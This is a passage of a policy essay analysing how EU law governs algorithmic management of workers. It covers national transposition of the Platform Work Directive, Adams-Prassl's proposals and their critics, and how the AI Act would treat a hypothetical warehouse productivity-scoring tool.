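Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Only four met the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Haász (2026) lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of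 the Directive.

A month before the deadline, Bronowicka and Kocher wrote in *Employees without Employers* (2026) that Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, had recently called on the government to present a draft bill. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

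Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their own country has put it into national law. The new rights therefore have little practical effect so far, and it is too early to know whether they work. Stawiska reported that trade unions also fear some governments plan to weaken existing labour law. Under Article 26, the Directive is not a valid reason to reduce the protection platform workers already have.

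### Extending the rules to everyone

Adams-Prassl and his colleagues called for a broader directive on algorithmic management in WIRED in January 2023. Others have reached similar conclusions. Cefaliello, Moore and Donoghue (2023) wanted a separate EU law because existing and proposed rules focus on how companies design technology and neglect risks, such as stress, that arise when employers use it. In *Artificial intelligence and work*, Wright (2025) reviewed European policy, found the AI Act insufficient on its own, and recommended EU or national employment legislation together with collective bargaining.

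The idea also has political support. Adams-Prassl, Ferreras and colleagues report in *Current AI Challenges to the Future(s) of Work* that members of the European Parliament pressed the responsible commissioner-designate to prioritise such a law. Parliament later considered extending the rules to all workers in an own-initiative report, for which its research service prepared a study in October 2025. Parliament can ask for a law, but the Commission decides whether to propose one and must give reasons if it declines. The Commission's web page *Future of Work in Europe* lists guidance on algorithmic management alongside the Platform Work Directive. Guidance may help employers who want to behave well, but workers can't sue an employer for ignoring it.

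Adams-Prassl restated all eight measures in his June 2026 brief and pointed out that the Directive leaves "traditional workers" unprotected. He gave "employment law in California" as an example for five of the measures, but the footnotes refer to AB-1651, a 2022 bill that never became law. The Blueprint had treated it as a bill. AB-1651 therefore provides no evidence of how such rules work in practice. Spain's 2021 Rider Law, which he also cited, is a better precedent. It requires companies to tell worker representatives how algorithms that affect working conditions operate.

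### Are the eight measures too weak or too strong?

Some critics of the Blueprint think it gives workers too little power. Zoe Adams and Johanna Wenckebach (2023) argue for co-determination, under which a works council could block an employer from installing a performance-scoring system. Adams-Prassl's brief recommends their article as further reading.

The Blueprint partly anticipates this. It treats consultation as a minimum and, where co-determination already exists, would extend it to algorithmic management. This would help German workers but do little for those in countries without co-determination. Adams-Prassl has since moved closer to his critics. In *Current AI Challenges*, he and his colleagues argue that workers invest their time and physical well-being in a company, much as shareholders invest money, and should share in governing it.

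Dan Calacci and Jake Stein (2023) object to the way data protection law treats workers as individuals with an interest in privacy. They think workers need data mainly to gain more collective control over their work, so workplace data should be largely a matter for co-determination. The Blueprint's measure on giving data to representatives goes some way towards this, but representatives can see a worker's data only if she consents. If half the staff refuse, the representatives may be unable to detect a pay gap. Dropping the consent requirement would let unions see the performance scores of workers who don't want them to. Giving representatives anonymised data by default might solve part of the problem.

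Employers' associations disagree, saying that existing law is enough. Their argument is reasonable for dismissal, which most European countries already regulate, but weaker for anonymous store-level scores. Cost is a more serious objection. The Blueprint defines algorithmic management so widely that a café with a scheduling spreadsheet might have to publish an impact assessment every year, and it proposes no exemption for small firms.

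Adams-Prassl and his co-authors reply that early consultation saves money, because correcting a faulty or unlawful system later is expensive. He developed this argument in June 2026 on *Reimagining the future of work*, a University of Oxford podcast from Accelerating AI Ethics. He said that companies adapting software they have bought can pay consultants who know the software but not the business, or work with the people who will use it every day.

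The choices at this stage can matter a great deal. A facial recognition system estimates how well a face matches a worker's, but Adams-Prassl and colleagues point out that the employer decides how good the match must be before the door opens. A strict setting may lock out legitimate staff, who will know about it sooner than a consultant would. On the podcast, Adams-Prassl added that employers often don't want the "creepiest features" of their software and may switch them on by accident. Worker representatives can notice when this happens and ask the employer to turn them off.

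He calls the result a "win-win scenario", in which workers accept the software and the employer gets a system that people use. This is plausible, and BT's experience with its engineers supports it. But his main example is Germany, where an employer often needs the works council's agreement before introducing monitoring software. Employers elsewhere may be less willing to listen if they only have to consult.

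## The AI Act as adopted, tested against the criticism

Outside platform work, employees have to rely on the AI Act for EU rules written specifically about AI. The EU adopted it in 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689 and largely kept the product safety structure of the 2021 proposal.

In his June 2026 brief, Adams-Prassl expects the Act to treat most algorithmic management systems as high-risk, but thinks it does little for workers. This is because some management software falls outside its definition of AI, product safety law doesn't account for the changing context in which an employer uses a system, and individuals gain no meaningful rights. In *Jeremias Adams-Prassl*, an early 2026 interview with the Catalan newspaper Ara, he also criticised the Act for applying a single set of rules to healthcare, finance and employment, where the problems are completely different. He thinks this burdens companies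 and gives people little protection. He did credit the Act with recognising, for the first time, that an AI supply chain contains several different actors.

### Which management software counts

Under Article 3, an AI system has to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A recital excludes software that only executes rules people wrote. Adams-Prassl is therefore right about the definition. The Act would not cover Amazon's dismissal rule in Baltimore if a program just counted the warnings, but it would cover a model that learned from scanner data which workers were likely to miss their targets. Either program could lead to a worker's dismissal, though the count is easy to explain and contest. The GDPR applies to both.

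An AI system used at work is high-risk if it appears in point 4 of Annex III. The adopted wording, quoted in full in Yusifli's *Labour Rights and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), differs from the 2021 proposal in two ways. It now covers any decision "affecting terms of work-related relationships", which presumably includes pay. But task allocation counts only if it depends on "individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". Software that assigns shifts purely from forecasts of customer demand may therefore not be high-risk, even if the shifts are bad for workers.

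Under Article 6(3), a system on the high-risk list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm and does not materially influence decisions, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares an assessment. The vendor decides whether its own system qualifies. This exemption was not in the Commission's proposal. Some member states worried in 2022 that the high-risk list was too broad, and the final wording appeared only in January 2024.

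Yusifli considers this exemption a loophole. Employers often use AI in separate modules that each do a small part of a manager's work, so each vendor could say that its own module decides nothing. But the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and the GDPR's definition of profiling expressly includes analysing or predicting someone's performance at work. A tool that scores individual workers therefore remains high-risk. According to the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines also do not treat a recruitment system as merely preparatory if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation. A tool that, for example, converts CVs into a common format is more likely to qualify.

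A vendor that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in the EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, and the Wolters Kluwer post on the Digital Omnibus objected that vendors could then certify their own exemption from the Act with hardly any scrutiny. Legislators kept a shortened registration, so outsiders will at least be able to see which vendors have claimed the exemption.

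### The ban on inferring emotions

Article 5 prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace and systems that use biometric data to deduce whether someone belongs to a trade union. These rules are the closest to the Blueprint, because documentation cannot make a banned system lawful. Adams-Prassl cites both in his brief as examples of the prohibitions he wants.

The ban on emotion recognition has an exception for medical and safety reasons. Yusifli fears that employers could use this exception to collect data on their workers' emotional state and then use the data for something else. For instance, a camera that watches a forklift driver for signs of distress also produces a record that a manager might want to use in the driver's next appraisal. The GDPR restricts such reuse, but the driver would have to know about it to challenge it.

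The ban on deducing union membership applies only to deductions from biometric data, so it would not cover a program that predicted union activity from emails or from anonymous figures about a whole store.

### A scoring tool in a warehouse

Suppose a software company launches a tool in 2028 that learns from scanner data, gives every warehouse worker a daily productivity score and recommends who should receive a formal warning. A private logistics company buys it. The tool evaluates individuals' performance, so it is high-risk and cannot use the exemption.

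| Stage | The vendor owes | The employer owes | The worker can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Risk management, checks of the data for bias, technical documentation, a design that allows human oversight, a conformity assessment and registration | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| Before use | Instructions that explain the tool's abilities and limits | Competent overseers, and notice to workers and their representatives | To know that the tool will be used on her |
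| During use | Monitoring of the product and reports of serious incidents | Use according to the instructions, relevant input data, monitoring, suspension if risks appear, and logs for at least six months | An official channel for complaints |
| After a decision | Cooperation with the authorities | An explanation of the tool's role | That explanation, if the decision affects her significantly |

The vendor has the most duties, but it carries out the conformity assessment itself, as in the 2021 proposal. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, left this unchanged. The vendor also knows nothing about this particular warehouse, including how heavy its parcels are.

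The employer knows the warehouse but has lighter duties. Article 26 requires it to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Unlike the Platform Work Directive, the article does not protect overseers whose managers object when they override the tool. In a Wolters Kluwer post of April 2021, the labour lawyer Valerio De Stefano noted that a leaked early draft of the Act would have let overseers disregard a system "without any reason to fear negative consequences". The Commission removed these words before it published its proposal.

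The logistics company also doesn't have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights. Article 27 requires this only of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some users of credit and insurance software. A public hospital that scored its porters with the same tool would have to do so. The logistics company would still need an impact assessment under the GDPR.

Before using the tool, the employer must inform the workers and their representatives that they "will be subject to" it. This improves on the 2021 proposal, which had no such duty. But the employer does not have to consult them, and Yusifli points out that workers often face AI systems as a fait accompli.

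Suppose the tool counts parcels but ignores their weight, and a worker who handles the heavy ones receives a warning. Under Article 86 she can ask her employer to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. A dismissal would meet the first condition, but a single warning might not.

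This right is an improvement on the GDPR because it applies even if a manager made the final decision. But if she learns that the score ignores weight, the Act doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider the warning. She can complain to the market surveillance authority (Yusifli, 2024, *The 'Bouncing Ball' Effect of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*), which can investigate the tool. To have the warning withdrawn, she would need to rely on national labour law or another legal basis. Adams-Prassl's view that the Act confers no meaningful rights is slightly too strong, since an explanation can help her bring that legal challenge.

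### One set of rules for every sector

The vendor of the warehouse tool must meet broadly the same requirements as a company that sells software for grading exams or scoring borrowers. In 2026 legislators accepted part of this criticism for physical products. They moved AI in machinery to the separate law on machines and told the Commission to identify where the Act's requirements duplicate those of other product laws, but they made no comparable adjustment for employment.

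Adams-Prassl's complaint about bureaucracy is harder to assess, because his own proposals would burden employers too. A company that had to publish an assessment of its algorithmic management every year might well prefer the AI Act. His objection makes more sense as a complaint that the Act's burden does too little for workers, since vendors must produce a great deal of paperwork that workers never see. But a general law makes that paperwork easier for vendors, who can prepare one set of documents for customers in many industries.

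Adams-Prassl told Ara that the Act's concrete measures on supply chains do not go very far. They now go a little further, because a company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's vendor on the information and technical access it will provide. Most free and open-source components are exempt. In 2026, the European Union added fines for breaching this duty.

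General-purpose AI makes these rules more important. If a manager uses an ordinary chatbot to rank staff for redundancy, the employer probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has given the chatbot a new purpose. It would then have all the duties in the vendor's column of the table. The chatbot's developer must normally help with documentation and access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough to exempt the developer, which would leave the employer with duties it cannot fulfil.

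### Harm that appears only in use

In *Making algorithmic management safe and healthy for workers*, Cefaliello, Moore and Donoghue (2023) argue that "safety by design", which means making a product safer before anyone uses it, fails for management software. Engineers can do this for cars because they know fairly well what happens in a crash. But the effects of management software depend on the targets and settings each employer chooses, and a system that learns may start treating people differently without anyone modifying it.

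Many of the risks are also psychological. Cefaliello and her co-authors cite a study by Tomprou and Lee, who found in five online experiments that employees trusted the employment relationship less when algorithms made more of the decisions. A vendor could test its software thoroughly and never discover this loss of trust. They therefore want risk assessment to continue while a system is in use, with channels for workers to report new dangers and trigger a review.

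The criticism was directed at the draft, and the adopted Act continues to apply after a system is sold. Vendors must monitor their products, and employers must watch for risks and suspend a system if necessary. But this leaves the monitoring to the companies that sold and bought the tool. Vendors have to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. A gradual rise in stress across a warehouse would probably not qualify until somebody became seriously ill. So the criticism still holds for the harms it focuses on most.

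Yusifli traces such weaknesses to the choice of a "risk-based" over a "rights-based" approach. A risk-based law sorts systems by how dangerous they are and requires companies to reduce the danger, while a rights-based law gives the people affected claims they can enforce. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit, whom Yusifli discusses, add that product safety law only requires a product to meet minimum requirements, whereas fundamental rights should be protected as much as possible.

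If the warehouse tool wrongly recommends a warning in two cases out of a hundred, it may still be accurate enough to sell as a product. But the average is irrelevant to the two workers, who need a way to get their warnings withdrawn. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because courts also weigh rights against other interests, and a right is of little use to someone who doesn't know that a program has scored her.

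### What the Act adds to existing law

The best case for the Act rests on that last point. Discrimination law usually helps only after someone has lost a job and found the evidence to sue, whereas the AI Act requires the vendor to look for bias before it sells the tool. To make this easier, the 2026 amendments let vendors and employers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, if they cannot detect bias without it. Wolters Kluwer's post criticises the safeguards on this processing as too easy to satisfy, but it is hard to check whether a program disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it.

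The documentation the Act requires can also serve as evidence. Under Article 77, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including equality bodies, can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. A rejected job applicant can't demand these files herself, but an equality body investigating her case could. Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement, including a trade union, may also complain to the authority.

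Companies have reasons to take the Act's duties seriously. Fines for breaching most of them can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. The Act also binds vendors outside the EU if their systems' output is used in the EU. Because it is a regulation, it applies directly, so workers don't have to wait for their governments to write it into national law, as most platform workers are still doing with the Platform Work Directive.

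Adams-Prassl's brief cites the Act's requirements on human oversight and accuracy as partial models for his proposals. How much those requirements achieve will depend on the national authorities. By 2026, delays in setting up these authorities had become one of the official reasons for postponing the rules.

### A floor or a ceiling for national law

In 2021, De Stefano worried mainly that the Act might leave workers worse off. Several member states ban or severely limit technology that monitors workers, and they often require employers to involve unions or works councils before introducing it. The Commission's proposal seemed to assume that employers could use any system that met its requirements. Since EU regulations override conflicting national laws, a vendor might have argued that a country could not restrict a tool with a valid CE marking. The Act would then have become a "ceiling"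 on worker protection instead of a "floor".

Article 2(11) of the adopted Act largely answers this criticism. It lets the EU and its member states keep or introduce laws that are more favourable to workers where employers use AI, and encourage or allow more favourable collective agreements. A German works council can therefore still block a scoring tool that complies with the Act. The 2026 amendments changed other parts of Article 2 but not this paragraph.

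The paragraph concerns how employers use AI, not how vendors design or sell it. If a country required independent testing of all hiring software before sale, vendors could object that the Act already regulates pre-sale testing. A ban on employers using untested software would be easier to defend, although it would affect vendors in much the same way. Courts may eventually have to decide which national rules govern use and which govern design or sale.

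Article 2(11) also only permits strong national rules, so a warehouse worker in a country without them has just the Act's rights to be notified, to get an explanation and to complain.

### No employment duties before December 2027

The bans in Article 5 on inferring emotions and union membership have applied since February 2025. The rules for high-risk systems at work were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Legislators said the delay was needed because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission had wanted the new date to depend on when standards became available, but according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the final dates apply even if standards are missing.

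The right to an explanation was not among the postponed provisions, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so probably no one can use the right before then.

The standards are behind schedule. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the European standards bodies decided in October 2025 to speed up their work. They can now skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation goes well, and deal with any comments in the next version. A union that objected to a draft might therefore have to wait for that version to have its objection addressed. Adams-Prassl had argued in 2022 that unions and employers should help to shape such standards.

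The standards bodies adopted EN 18286, on quality management, in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EVS, the Estonian standards body, describes it as the first harmonised standard for the Act and says it is not specific to any sector. It deals with how a vendor organises its work, so it is unlikely to settle what makes a productivity score fair. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies following a standard are presumed to comply only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

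The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) in May 2026. The final version is due by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). Market surveillance authorities will probably start from the guidelines, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Separate guidelines will cover the duties of providers and deployers.

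Even after December 2027, many workers may see no change. The Act will not apply to high-risk systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. A vendor that has lawfully sold one copy of its scoring tool before the deadline can keep selling the same version afterwards. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes employers, so on its wording a company using an old tool would not have to give its workers notice or an explanation. Public authorities must bring their older systems into line by August 2030, but private employers have no deadline.
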